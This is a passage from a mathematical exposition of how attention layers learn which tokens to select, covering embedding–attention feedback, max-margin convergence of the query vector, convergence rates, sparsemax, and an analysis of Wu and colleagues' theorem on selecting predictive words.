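But this also means the query learns a list of words rather than a general idea of opinion. Training on "superb" has almost no effect on the logit of "excellent", because their random vectors are unrelated. A word that never occurs in training keeps its initial embedding, so its sentiment value is near zero and its logit is usually well below those of the selected words.

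Sun and Lu (2020) analyzed a similar model earlier, in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, and identified the overlap between the query and output vector, p·v, as a potential problem. They train the embeddings, query and output vector together and divide the logits by a scaling factor λ. When p·v is positive, the updates that raise the sentiment values of positive words also raise their logits, while the updates for negative words lower both. This effect is proportional to 1/λ, whereas the updates that favour predictive words of both kinds are proportional to 1/λ². A large λ can therefore let the overlap dominate, giving positive and negative words logits of opposite signs. A word could then have a low logit even though it strongly predicts the label. Their argument assumes balanced data in which positive and negative words are mirror images of each other.

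### How embeddings and attention reinforce each other

Training only the query after one embedding step makes the mathematics tractable, but most models train all their parameters together. In that case, a word with more attention weight receives larger changes to its embedding, and as the embedding becomes more useful, the word gains more weight. *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2020) derives an exact relationship between a word's attention weight and its embedding for a simple topic classification task.

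In this setup, each text has one topic word, which determines the label, and m other words drawn from a large dictionary. Every word has an embedding, which the classifier uses, and a separate key vector, whose dot product with the query is the word's logit. Training updates the keys and holds the query fixed, which does not restrict the logits the model can produce. Because the keys are separate from the embeddings, the model can give "superb" and "dull" equally high logits but opposite sentiment values.

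The derivation treats the embeddings of the other words as constant and close to zero. Suppose the query has length 1 and the topic word has embedding E, logit a and weight q. If a small training step changes the embedding by ΔE, it changes the logit by

Δa = (1 − q) E·ΔE,

because the topic word's embedding differs from the weighted average by (1 − q)E. If the other logits are zero, 1/(1 − q) equals 1 + exp(a)/m. And E·ΔE is the change in half the squared length of E. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives

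a + (exp(a) − 1)/m = ‖E‖²/2.

In a text with 20 other words, a topic word with a logit of 1 has an embedding of length 1.5 and gets 12% of the attention weight. At a logit of 3, the length is 2.8 and the weight is 50%. At a logit of 5, the length is 5.0 and the weight is 88%. The classifier does not appear in the formula because it affects the changes in the logit and the embedding through the same error signal, which cancels. For a fixed linear classifier whose class vectors are linearly independent, Lu and colleagues also prove that the model ends up attending to the topic word in every text and that the loss approaches zero.

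Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 800 synthetic training texts with four topics, 20 non-topic words per text and a dictionary of 5,000 non-topic words. The formula matched the measured logits and lengths for a fixed linear classifier, a trained linear classifier and a trained two-layer network. All three models classified every test text correctly. The simpler classifiers produced larger logits for the topic words. The researchers attribute this to the more flexible classifiers reducing more of the error themselves.

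To test whether the two processes speed each other up, the researchers froze either the logits or the embeddings in the model with the trained linear classifier. Embeddings grew faster when the logits could also change, and logits initially grew faster when the embeddings could change. The loss fell fastest when both were trainable, although all versions eventually reached 100% accuracy, so the main benefit of attention in this task was faster training. *Context Staircase* describes a similar pattern in a task with informative "anchor" tokens and noise tokens. As training went on, the anchors received much more attention and their embeddings grew faster.

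The feedback can also work in the wrong direction at first. If the random initial embedding of a topic word points toward the wrong label, the word's logit falls, which lowers its weight and slows the correction of its embedding. In Lu and colleagues' example, this phase lasted a few hundred passes through the data. It ended because a frequent topic word still gets enough updates to point its embedding toward the correct label.

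Agarwal and colleagues find the same feedback loop in attention heads in general. They compare it to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. Attention corresponds to the assignment, and the averaged vectors correspond to the centres. They present this as an analogy, not a proof that training improves the model at each such step. Either attention or the vectors can learn faster, and which one does affects how much the model ends up relying on attention.

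### From frequent words to reliable ones

Assuming that other words stay constant is reasonable when each is rare, as in Lu and colleagues' synthetic data. The assumption fails in the four-review corpus, where "film" occurs in every review and its logit initially falls as fast as the logit of "superb" rises. Real reviews also have many common filler words, so Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Test accuracy was 76.7% with the fixed classifier and 79.6% with the trained linear one. Most of the 50 words with the largest logits stayed close to the formula.

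"Best" occurs in 128 training examples, of which 103 are positive. "Powerful" occurs in only 36, but all of them are positive. Early in training, the embedding of "best" grew much faster than that of "powerful", and "best" received more weight in a sentence that contained both words. Later, the logit of "best" fell while that of "powerful" rose.

"Best" leads early because of its signed frequency, the number of positive examples minus the number of negative ones. This is 78 for "best" and 36 for "powerful", so if the sentences have similar lengths, the first gradient step moves "best" about twice as far. The later reversal comes from changes in g, since the counts stay fixed. As the sentiment value of "best" rises, its positive examples become easier to classify and contribute less to the gradient, while its 25 negative examples become harder and contribute more. If "best" had all the weight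 in every example, these contributions would cancel at a sentiment value of log(103/25), or about 1.4. "Powerful" has no negative examples, so its sentiment value can keep rising. Once it exceeds that of "best", the covariance rule moves weight from "best" to "powerful" in positive sentences that contain both.

The same shift occurred across the dataset. At first, the words with the largest logit in each sentence were mostly frequent words with a weak connection to the label. By the end of training, they were rarer on average and much more one-sided. Lu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to sentences with no one-sided words, or only ones too rare for the model to learn. Wu and colleagues' result about the first step therefore describes early learning well, but the ranking of words by signed frequency may not last.

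### When the informative tokens share a direction

In the four-review corpus, "superb" and "dull" share nothing that marks them as opinion words. A readout can also be applied to the hidden states of a language model, which may represent "this is an opinion" separately from "this is positive". *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) studies such a case. Prompt-tuning adapts a pretrained model by training a few extra input vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. When one extra vector is added to a one-layer model, the vector's contribution is the same attention readout, applied to fixed token vectors and with a trainable output vector.

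A fraction ζ of the tokens in each text is relevant. Each relevant token equals k* + y v*, where k* marks relevance under both labels and v* indicates the label. The remaining tokens are random noise. Oymak and colleagues start with the query and output vector at zero and take three gradient steps on the squared error, each on a separate part of the training data:

1. A step on the output vector moves it toward v*. The attention is still a plain average, so this step corresponds to learning the signed frequencies.
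2. A step on the query moves it toward k*.
3. Another step on the output vector uses the new attention weights, which now favour the relevant tokens.

The covariance formula explains the second step. If k* and v* are orthogonal, relevant tokens score above average under both labels, so every text pulls the query toward k*. The pulls along v* have opposite signs for positive and negative texts and cancel, as in the four-review corpus. To leading order, the step is proportional to ζ(1 − ζ), so it vanishes when every token is relevant and there is nothing to select.

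In their analysis, if k* and v* are correlated, the query also picks up a component along v*, which is the overlap that Sun and Lu warn about. The query can also turn away from k* if the first step is too large. Unlike the logistic loss, the squared error penalizes outputs that overshoot the target, so attending less to the relevant tokens can reduce the loss.

Oymak and colleagues prove that if the first training step is small and the second is large, the relevant tokens get almost all the attention weight, including in new texts. The proof requires k* to be long enough for relevant tokens to stand out from the noise. The number of training examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to d and to the fourth power of 1/ζ, so halving ζ, the share of relevant tokens, requires about 16 times as many examples.

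In a simulation with 500 tokens per text, 50 dimensions, 10% relevant tokens and 500 training examples, the attention model's error approached zero as k* became longer. According to the paper's formula, a linear classifier on the plain average would misclassify about 38% of the texts even with the best output vector. A query that has learned k* can also pick out relevant tokens that did not appear in the training data, which the query in Wu and colleagues' model cannot do.

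### Learning a query without labels

A query can find a shared direction without labels. In *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, Truong trains a query of length 1 to maximize the expected squared length of the weighted average. Some tokens contain a hidden direction plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. The gradient again has the covariance form, but the token score is the dot product of a token with the weighted average. Tokens with higher scores gain weight, which moves the average further toward what they have in common.

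By the theorem, the query converges to the hidden direction or its opposite as the numbers of informative and noise tokens grow. In 30 simulated runs, the mean alignment was 0.9965, where 1 is perfect. With 500 informative tokens, it stayed close to 1 as the number of noise tokens rose from 500 to 10,000.

Even a query that points in the right direction may not select the informative tokens. The query has a fixed length, so an informative token's logit exceeds a noise token's by only a limited amount on average. If this difference is 1, a perfectly aligned query gives 500 informative tokens 73% of the total weight when there are 500 noise tokens, but only 12% when there are 10,000. Truong's proof that the informative tokens get all the weight requires them to vastly outnumber the noise tokens, so it doesn't apply to a long review with one telling word.

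Training without labels also cannot teach the query to separate features that predict the label from features that are merely common. In film reviews, the strongest shared direction might well represent that the text is about a film.

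## Where does the query vector converge?

If training continues indefinitely, the query vector usually grows without bound, making the attention weights ever sharper, while its direction approaches a limit. With fixed embeddings and a fixed output vector, this limit is a max-margin direction, the direction of the shortest query that ranks one token in each training text above all the others by a margin of at least 1. Which tokens it ranks first depends on the token scores, the geometry of the embeddings, and where training starts.

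### Margins in logistic regression

The idea comes from linear classification. Suppose each text is a single vector x_i with a label y_i of +1 or −1, and some weight vector w classifies every training text correctly, meaning y_i w·x_i > 0. Usually infinitely many directions of w achieve this. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) uses the shortest w with y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every text. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, at a distance of 1/‖w‖. These nearest points, called support vectors, are the only ones that determine w.

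Logistic regression has no such constraint. Once w classifies all texts correctly, making it longer always lowers the logistic loss, so gradient descent lengthens it forever. Its direction still converges to that of the SVM, whatever the starting point. This is because, for a long w, the loss on a text is about exp(−y_i w·x_i), so almost all of the remaining loss comes from the texts closest to the boundary, and training mostly moves the boundary away from them. Soudry and colleagues proved the convergence in 2018, and Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, take it as the model for their own results on attention.

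### The token-separation problem

Tarzanagh and colleagues apply this idea to attention. Here the query has to separate tokens within the same text, whereas an SVM separates texts with different labels. Let k_it be the key vector of token t in text i, which in the basic model is just the token's embedding. For a selection of one token α_i in each text, the problem is to find the shortest p such that

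p·(k_iα_i − k_it) ≥ 1 for every text i and every other token t.

For example, suppose two texts each contain a token with key (0, 0), and the selected token has key (1, 0) in the first text and (0, 1) in the second. The constraints are p₁ ≥ 1 and p₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is p = (1, 1). Multiplying this query by 5 gives each selected token a lead of 5 and a weight of 0.993.

We can also solve the problem for the four-review corpus of the previous section, selecting "superb" in the positive reviews and "dull" in the negative ones. If the initial embeddings have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal to each other and to v, the solution is

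p = 0.6 (E_superb + E_dull) − 0.4 (E_film + E_plot + E_cast).

The two selected words have logits of 0.6 and the other three have logits of −0.4. The logit of "film" initially falls twice as fast as those of "plot" and "cast" because the word is more frequent, but a lower logit also means less attention weight, so training then pushes "film" down less. The difference between the logits levels off at about ln 2, or 0.7, which becomes negligible as the query grows, so a filler word's frequency does not matter in the limit.

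The problem does not always have a solution, because a single query must rank all words in the same order for every text. If "terrific" and "boring" both occur in a positive review and in a negative review, "terrific" has the higher token score in the positive review and "boring" in the negative one. The query would then have to rank each word above the other, which is impossible. The convergence theorems do not cover such data, and Tarzanagh and colleagues leave this case to future work.

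They do prove that a solution exists if all labels are positive, each text has a single best token, and the key-query matrix W is invertible. Some query then gives each token a logit equal to its sentiment value, so the best token has the largest logit. This construction fails when the texts have both positive and negative labels, for the same reason that the query in the four-review corpus cannot point along v.

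### Why the smallest gap determines the direction

The first theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues concerns the regularization path, which contains, for every length R, the query with the lowest training loss among all queries of length at most R. Suppose every text has exactly one token with the highest token score, and some query can separate these tokens from the others. Then, as R grows, the direction of the path converges to the max-margin direction for these globally best tokens.

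The proof compares two queries of length R. Let M be the length of the shortest separating query. A query in the max-margin direction gives every selected token a lead of at least R/M, so the other tokens in a text together get a weight of at most T exp(−R/M). A query in a different direction gives the selected token in at least one text a smaller lead, say (1 − δ)R/M, so the other tokens in that text get a weight of at least exp(−(1 − δ)R/M)/T. For large R, this weight is exponentially larger than T exp(−R/M), so the loss is higher.

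These two bounds cross only when R/M is 2 ln(T)/δ. For a text of 239 tokens and a lead that is 10% too small, this is a logit gap of about 110, whereas a gap of 7.7 gives the leading token 90% of the weight. The bounds are crude, but they suggest that a model can select its tokens long before its query is close to the limiting direction.

The theorem holds for any strictly decreasing loss with a well-behaved derivative, including −y f, which has no exponential tail. The margin result in attention comes from the exponential in the softmax, whereas in logistic regression it depends on how the loss decays. Also unlike in logistic regression, the loss does not approach zero when v is fixed, because even perfect selection leaves the loss of the selected tokens, which is 0.13 in the four-review corpus.

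### Gradient descent can settle on a second-best token

Finding the regularization path requires the global minimum at every query length, but gradient descent only follows the local slope. Theorem 2 of Tarzanagh and colleagues assumes that in each text, all tokens except the best one have the same score. Under this assumption, gradient descent with a small enough step size makes the query's length go to infinity from any starting point. If there is only one training text, the query's direction also converges to the max-margin direction for the best token.

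The restriction to one text is necessary. Tarzanagh and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane with two texts of two tokens each, in which two starting points lead to two different directions. To see how this can happen, suppose the best token's key minus the other token's key is (1, 0) in text A and (−2, 1) in text B. The shortest query that selects both best tokens is (1, 3). If training starts at (10, 0), the best token leads by 10 in text A but trails by 20 in text B. Its weight in text B is about e⁻²⁰, so text B pulls the query back with a strength of that order. Text A pushes the query further along (1, 0) with a strength of order e⁻¹⁰, which is about 22,000 times as large. This ratio increases as the query grows, so training never corrects the selection in text B.

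The general result, Theorem 3, allows any number of texts and arbitrary token scores. For a given selection, the neighbors of a selected token are the tokens that the max-margin query ranks exactly 1 below it. The selection is locally optimal if every selected token has a higher score than all its neighbors. Tokens ranked further down may have higher scores. If training starts with a long enough query that points close enough to the max-margin direction of a locally optimal selection, the query grows without bound and its direction converges to the max-margin direction.

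In an example from Tarzanagh and colleagues, a text has three tokens with keys (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1). Let their scores be 0, 1 and 2. The shortest query that selects the middle token by a margin of at least 1 is (1, 0). It places the worst token exactly 1 below the middle token and the best token 1.1 below. Only the worst token is therefore a neighbor, and because its score is lower, the middle token is locally optimal even though it is only second-best.

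When the second-best token has most of the weight, the worst token pushes the query along (1, 0) and the best token pulls it along (−1.1, 1). The relative strength of the pull is exp(p₂ − 0.1p₁). Over time, these two forces make a long query settle on the second-best token if it starts with p₂ < 0.1p₁ − 2.4, and on the best token otherwise. A query that starts at (5, −3) settles on the second-best token. A query that starts at (10, 0) points exactly in the max-margin direction for the second-best token but still turns to the best token, because it would need an initial length of more than 24 to stay. If training starts at zero, the first step goes along (−0.1, 1), toward the best token.

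The query vector moves away from the second-best token less easily when that token scores almost as high as the best one. With scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, starting at (3, 0) is enough to keep the query vector on the second-best token. The loss from selecting it instead of the best token is also small.

Theorem 4 addresses the converse, whether there are other limits. It assumes that all token scores are distinct and the keys are in general position, which rules out exact coincidences. If a direction is not the max-margin direction of any locally optimal selection, the regularization path does not converge to it, even if queries are restricted to an arbitrarily narrow cone around it. The theorem covers only the regularization path, so it does not by itself exclude other limits for gradient descent.

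For gradient descent, the evidence is experimental. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained queries on four random texts of six tokens each, with 1,000 trials at each of several dimensions between 2 and 500. In two dimensions, the query often failed to select one token per text. In higher dimensions, it almost always did, and its direction had an average correlation of 0.997 with the corresponding max-margin direction. In fewer than 1% of the trials, a neighbor scored higher than the selected token, usually only slightly higher. The share of trials that reached the globally best tokens increased with the dimension.

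### Training the output vector as well

If training also adjusts v, the token scores change during training and two margins matter. For a given query, each text contributes one averaged vector, and v is trained like a logistic regression classifier on these vectors. If the vectors are separable, v converges to the SVM direction, which has the largest label margin, 1/‖v‖. The best token selection is now the one that maximizes this label margin.

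In Theorem 5, Tarzanagh and colleagues assume that giving any weight to tokens other than the selected ones shrinks the label margin. Under this assumption, on the regularization path with separate length limits for the query vector p and the classifier v, p converges to the solution of the token-separation problem and v converges to the SVM solution for the selected tokens.

This assumption is too strong if some texts are easy to classify. Suppose keys and embeddings are the same, and three texts each contain a filler token at (0, 0). The selected tokens are (1, 1) in a positive text, (1, −1) in a negative text, and (0.5, 1.5) in another positive text. The SVM solution is v = (0, 1). The first two texts lie exactly on the margin, but the third has a value of 1.5, so it lies outside the margin and is not a support vector. Its average would still lie outside the margin if its filler token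 received a little weight.

By Theorem 6, the selected token has to lead by at least 1 only in texts that are support vectors of v, while in other texts its lead just can't be negative. This looser constraint changes the query in the example from (1.25, 0.25) to (1, 0), but it applies only in the limit. Training still has to raise the weight of the selected token in the easy text to at least two-thirds, because below that the text's average lies inside the margin.

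Theorem 6 also assumes that the query ends up selecting one token per text, and both theorems cover only the regularization path. Tarzanagh and colleagues leave gradient descent on p and v together as an open problem. Vasudeva and colleagues later solved a special case in which each text has two random tokens and the label depends only on the one drawn from the distribution with the larger variance. The dimension must also grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of texts. Under these conditions, the key-query matrix converges in direction to its max-margin solution. They prove a weaker guarantee for the output vector, whose label margin approaches at least a quarter of the largest possible margin.

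### How fast the direction converges

The example with selected keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows why the direction converges slowly. Suppose the selected tokens have scores 1 and 4, and the shared token has score 0. Each text then affects only one coordinate of the query. Once the selected tokens have most of the weight, coordinate j grows at rate C_j exp(−p_j), where C_j is half the token score times the probability of the wrong label. Here, C₁ is 0.134 and C₂ is 0.036. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), p_j is about ln(C_j t). Both coordinates grow like ln t, while the difference between them approaches ln(0.134/0.036), or 1.3.

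| Training time | Query | Angle to the max-margin direction | Smaller weight on a selected token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁴ | (7.2, 5.9) | 6° | 0.997 |
| 10⁶ | (11.8, 10.5) | 3° | 0.99997 |
| 10⁹ | (18.7, 17.4) | 2° | 0.99999997 |

The text with the lower score has more influence on the query because the model is less confident about it. Tarzanagh and colleagues observed the same bias in simulations with the logistic loss, but with −y f as the loss, the bias was toward the token with the higher score. Both biases fade as the query grows, but they would still be present in a model trained for a realistic number of steps.

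*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) proves a convergence rate for plain gradient descent with a fixed output vector. If the key-query matrix starts near the max-margin direction of a locally optimal selection and has a large enough norm, its norm grows at least like ln k over k steps. One minus the cosine of its angle to the limiting direction is at most of order (ln ln k)²/ln k. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this bound is 0.54 after 1,600 steps and 0.44 after a billion. In the two-text example, one minus the cosine falls faster, like 1/(ln k)², which is still very slow.

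Plain gradient descent converges slowly, mainly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the query gets longer. Normalized gradient descent divides each gradient by its length, so every step has the same size. With small steps, it follows almost the same curve as plain gradient descent, but much faster. In the two-text example, 1,000 normalized steps of length 0.1 give a query of length about 100, whose direction is within 1° of the limit. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need around 10³² steps to get there.

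Vasudeva and colleagues prove that with normalized steps and a fixed output vector, the norm grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and one minus the cosine falls at least as fast as t^(−3/4). Their result holds for any initial direction and more than one text, but it requires that all tokens other than the best one have equal scores and that tokens be nearly orthogonal. The orthogonality condition requires the dot product between a token and a filler token from another text to be smaller than the token's squared length by a factor that grows with the number of texts times their length. A word like "film" therefore cannot have the same vector in two texts, because its dot product with itself is its squared length. Even the four-review corpus violates this condition.

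In Vasudeva and colleagues' result for joint training, the norm grows only like ln t because the proof requires shrinking steps for the key-query matrix. The direction therefore converges at a rate of order 1/ln t, even though the training loss vanishes much faster. They also tested normalized steps on full models. When they fine-tuned BERT on two language tasks, normalized steps reduced the loss much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent and about as fast as the Adam optimizer. On image data, normalized steps were slower than ordinary ones.

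### How the training method changes the limit

The max-margin direction depends on how length is measured, which depends on the training method. Julistiono and colleagues study mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. For a parameter r greater than 1, the limit minimizes the sum of the r-th powers of the entries' absolute values. Gradient descent is the case r = 2, which minimizes ordinary length. If the only constraint is 2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, gradient descent converges to a direction in which the first entry is twice the second. With r = 1.1, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, so the query depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

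Transformers of three sizes trained on the IMDB reviews reached 83.4% to 83.7% accuracy with r = 1.1 and 81.1% to 82.2% with gradient descent. On five short made-up reviews, such as "the movie was fantastic", the model trained with r = 1.1 put more attention on the decisive word than the one trained with gradient descent in three cases and less in two. The accuracy gain is consistent across sizes, but five sentences are too few to show that it comes from better token selection.

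Splitting the key-query matrix into two factors also changes the limit. Transformers train a key matrix K and a query matrix Q, and only their product KQᵀ affects the logits. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient flow on both factors minimizes the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Training the product directly minimizes its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors low-rank matrices. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that a limiting direction exists, that the initial loss is small, and that all tokens except the best have equal scores. It also requires either diagonal K and Q or a special alignment between the data and the initial matrices.

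For one query vector shared by all texts, the two norms lead to the same result. The logits then depend on the matrix only through a single vector p, and the matrix that produces p with the smallest norm has rank one. A rank-one matrix has the same nuclear and Frobenius norm, so both problems choose the same p. The difference matters when the query varies between texts, as in the later layers of BERT. (The theorem of Sheen and colleagues for non-diagonal matrices in fact requires orthogonal queries in different texts, so it does not apply to a shared query.)

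### How sharp attention gets in long texts

The token-separation problem asks for the same gap in a text of three words as in one of a thousand, but the weight that this gap produces depends on the length. If one token leads by a gap of a and the other T − 1 tokens have equal logits, the leading token has a weight of

1 / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−a)).

A weight of 0.9 therefore requires a gap of ln(9(T − 1)), which is about 7.7 for the average IMDB review of 239 tokens.

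| Tokens in the text | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight at a gap of 7.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.996 |
| 239 | 7.7 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.18 |

The required gap grows only logarithmically with the text length T, but the gaps that a trained query produces do not grow with T. Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows with ln T could compensate, unless one of the additional words has a larger logit than the word that should get the most attention, which is more likely in longer texts.

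Length also affects how long training takes. With plain gradient descent from equal weights, and if we treat the model's confidence as constant, the time to reach a weight of 0.9 is proportional to about

(T − 1) + 2 ln(9(T − 1)) + 9.

This takes 16 times as long for a text of 239 tokens as for a text of three. In the longer text, 95% of the time passes before the weight reaches one half, because the query vector changes slowly while the weight is small.

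Normalized steps shorten this phase. Vasudeva and colleagues derive a bound for the weight of the best token in which a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps multiplies (T − 1). The number of additional steps needed for a longer text therefore grows only logarithmically with its length T. However, the bound applies only after an initial period that can grow polynomially with T.

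In practice, attention does get sharper as the weights grow. When Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on small images for 400 epochs, the attention of its [CLS] token was spread over the whole image at first and gradually concentrated on a few patches, while the norm of the last layer's key-query matrix increased. Wang and colleagues study a model that receives the relevant positions as part of its input, and prove that its error also goes to zero on sequences longer than those in training. In their experiments, the model generalized to longer sequences with position codes drawn anew at random each time, but not with fixed codes.

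Many training setups include weight decay, which penalizes the norm of the parameters and so stops the query from growing without bound. A max-margin limit then describes the direction the query approaches as the penalty shrinks toward zero. The sharpness of the trained model's attention depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of the text.

### Weights that reach exactly zero

Sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax, replaces the exponential with a cutoff:

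q_i = max(a_i − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1. For logits of 2, 0 and 0, τ is 1 and the weights are exactly 1, 0 and 0. In general, a token gets all the weight as soon as it leads every other token by at least 1, however many there are. The gap needed for a weight of 0.9 is at most 0.9 at any length, compared with 7.7 for the softmax at 239 tokens.

This condition is also the constraint in the token-separation problem, so the shortest separating query is the shortest query with which sparsemax selects the chosen tokens exactly. With softmax, the learned query approaches this separating query only in direction.

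But training with sparsemax may not find that query. Once every selected token's score exceeds the other tokens' scores by more than 1, small changes to the query don't change the output, so the gradient with respect to the query is zero. Training can therefore stop at any separating query, even one that doesn't point in the max-margin direction.

The zeros can also cause problems earlier in training. If a useful word's logit is below the threshold in a text, its weight there is zero and the text gives no signal to raise the logit. Softmax always gives such a signal, although it can be extremely small, as in the example where the model never corrected its choice in text B.

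Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter s that gives softmax at s = 1 and sparsemax at s = 2. For s > 1, a token gets all the weight once its score leads all others by 1/(s − 1). With s = 1.5, the required gap is 2, again regardless of text length. As s approaches 1, this gap goes to infinity, which is why the softmax query has to keep growing.

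## When does the query select only the predictive words?

Wu and colleagues prove that, on simple enough data, the query eventually gives the predictive word in each text the largest logit. Their theorem does not rule out ties with irrelevant words, although there is good reason to expect such ties to break. If some training labels are wrong, the query may select other words in the mislabelled texts, but the classifier can still be accurate on new texts.

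### The result for clean labels

The theorem applies to the two-stage training described earlier. The first stage is a single gradient step of size η, which gives each word a sentiment value of about ηα_w/2. The second stage is gradient flow on the query alone.

The data must satisfy the paper's Assumption 1, which requires each text to contain exactly one completely predictive token and all its other tokens to be irrelevant. The four-review corpus satisfies this, but the IMDB review that combines "boring" and "painful" with "terrific" does not.

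Under this assumption, one token in each text has a high token score and the others score near zero, so nothing would cause an irrelevant word to rank above a predictive one. Freezing the embeddings also rules out later changes in the sentiment values, such as the shift from "best" to "powerful" that Lu and colleagues observed.

If the step size and the dimension are large enough, Theorem 4.3 holds with high probability over the random starting values:

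1. The norm of the query grows without bound.
2. If the query's direction converges, the limit selects the predictive token in every text.
3. This limit is the max-margin direction for the tokens it selects.

The third part assumes that the token-separation problem from the previous section has a solution for this selection, and Lemma 4.2 shows that it has exactly one. If some query selects these tokens and its smallest gap across all texts is τ, then dividing the query by τ makes every gap at least 1. Two different queries cannot both be the shortest solution, because the query halfway between them would satisfy the same constraints and be shorter.

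Compared with the earlier convergence theorems, this one allows many texts, both labels, a random start, and words that occur in several texts. But it assumes that the token scores are much simpler and that the direction converges.

### The three steps of the proof

The first step is to show that the gradient of the loss is nonzero at every query of finite norm. Since the embedding has more dimensions than the vocabulary has words, there is a direction that raises the logit of "superb" and leaves all other logits unchanged. Moving the query in this direction shifts weight from irrelevant words to "superb" in the positive reviews and has no effect on the negative ones. This lowers the loss wherever the query is. Along gradient flow, the gradient goes to zero, so the query's norm must go to infinity.

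The second part of the argument compares losses. Suppose the limit did not select "superb" in "superb film plot". As the query grew, the weight on "superb" would vanish, and the output would be close to zero because the other two words have sentiment values near zero. The loss on this review would approach ln 2, about 0.69, so the average loss over n texts would be at least 1/(2n). But the average loss is already below 1/(2n) after the first gradient step, because that step is so large that even a plain average of the words classifies every text with great confidence. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the limit must select "superb".

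The third step uses the same exponential comparison as the earlier max-margin results. Let p̂ be the shortest query that separates the selected tokens from the rest by a gap of at least 1 in every text, and suppose the query's direction converges to something else. Rescaled to the length of p̂, that limit gives a gap below 1 in at least one text. As the query grows, the texts with the smallest gaps dominate the gradient. Moving along p̂ widens those gaps faster than moving along the supposed limit, so the gradient pulls the query toward p̂. Wu and colleagues turn this into an inequality between the query's speed along p̂ and the growth of its norm. Integrating the inequality shows that the cosine of the angle between the query and p̂ goes to 1, which contradicts the assumption.

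### Two open points

The query's direction may not converge even as its norm grows, since the query could in principle keep turning. Wu and colleagues assume that the direction converges but do not prove it.

The second step of the proof also rules out only selections that omit a predictive word. Suppose "superb" and "plot" tie for the largest logit. In the limit, the output is half the sentiment value of "superb". With the smallest step size the theorem allows for this corpus, that value is 48, so the output is 24 and the loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A bound of 1/(2n) cannot rule out such a tie. In slides prepared in November 2025, Wu and colleagues state explicitly that the query can also select irrelevant tokens.

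By Lemma 4.4, the query's limiting direction cannot select every token in every text. A direction that gives all the words in each text the same logit has no effect on the attention weights, so the loss is flat along it and training never moves the query that way. Since the query's norm grows without bound, the query cannot converge to such a direction. Wu and colleagues conclude that if the vocabulary has only one irrelevant word, the limiting direction selects only the predictive words.

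Lemma 4.5 gives a sufficient condition for larger vocabularies. The limit selects only the predictive words if the dimension is large enough and the shortest query that makes this selection is shorter, by some fixed percentage, than the shortest query for every other possible selection.

### Checking the condition on the four reviews

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the initial embeddings have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal to each other and to v. If a query gives M words a logit of x and the remaining U words a logit of x − 1, its squared norm is Mx² + U(1 − x)². (A component along v would not help here, because "superb" and "dull" mirror each other.) The minimum is at x = U/(M + U), where the squared norm is

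MU/(M + U).

| Words with the largest logit | Words ranked below them | Norm of the shortest query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb, dull | film, plot, cast | √1.2 ≈ 1.10 |
| superb, dull, film | plot, cast | √1.2 ≈ 1.10 |
| superb, dull, plot, cast | film | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

The lemma requires the first query to be the shortest, but the third is shorter, so the lemma does not apply to this corpus. We can confirm that the third is shorter without using the formula, because the query −E_film has length 1 and already ranks "film" below the other four words by a gap of 1.

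In their preprint, Wu and colleagues expect the condition to hold when all predictive words have equally large signed frequencies, as they do here. They estimate that the shortest query gives selected words a logit of about 1 and all others about 0, so its norm is about the square root of the number of selected words. The estimated norms are 1.41 for the first selection and 2 for the third, which would satisfy the condition. But these queries are not the shortest, because only differences between logits matter. Subtracting a constant from all the logits preserves those differences and can shorten the query considerably.

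The difficulty is not specific to this corpus. Suppose there are m predictive words and k irrelevant ones, the predictive words are all equally frequent, and each of them occurs with every irrelevant word. Selecting only the predictive words then takes a squared norm of mk/(m + k). Ranking a single irrelevant word below everything else takes (m + k − 1)/(m + k). The first number exceeds the second by

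(m − 1)(k − 1)/(m + k),

which is positive whenever there are at least two words of each kind. With 100 predictive and 1,000 irrelevant words, the norms are 9.5 and just under 1. Random embeddings in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so they give nearly the same norms. For data like these, the condition can hold only if there is a single irrelevant word, and Lemma 4.4 already covers that case.

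### Why ties should break anyway

The condition in Lemma 4.5 is sufficient but not necessary, so training need not settle on a tie when the condition fails. The gradient suggests that it doesn't, because two tied words both keep a large weight, and training quickly separates them if their token scores differ.

For the third selection in the table, suppose the four tied words have a logit of 0, "film" has a logit of −10, and "superb" has a sentiment value of 2, as in the earlier example with a step size of 24. In "superb film plot", "superb" and "plot" each have about half the weight, the output is about 1, and the probability of the wrong label is 0.27. By the covariance formula, the logit of "superb" rises at a rate of 0.067 and that of "plot" falls at the same rate. The logit of "film" falls at a rate of only 0.000006 because "film" has almost no weight. The logits of "superb" and "plot"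 therefore each change about 11,000 times as fast as that of "film".

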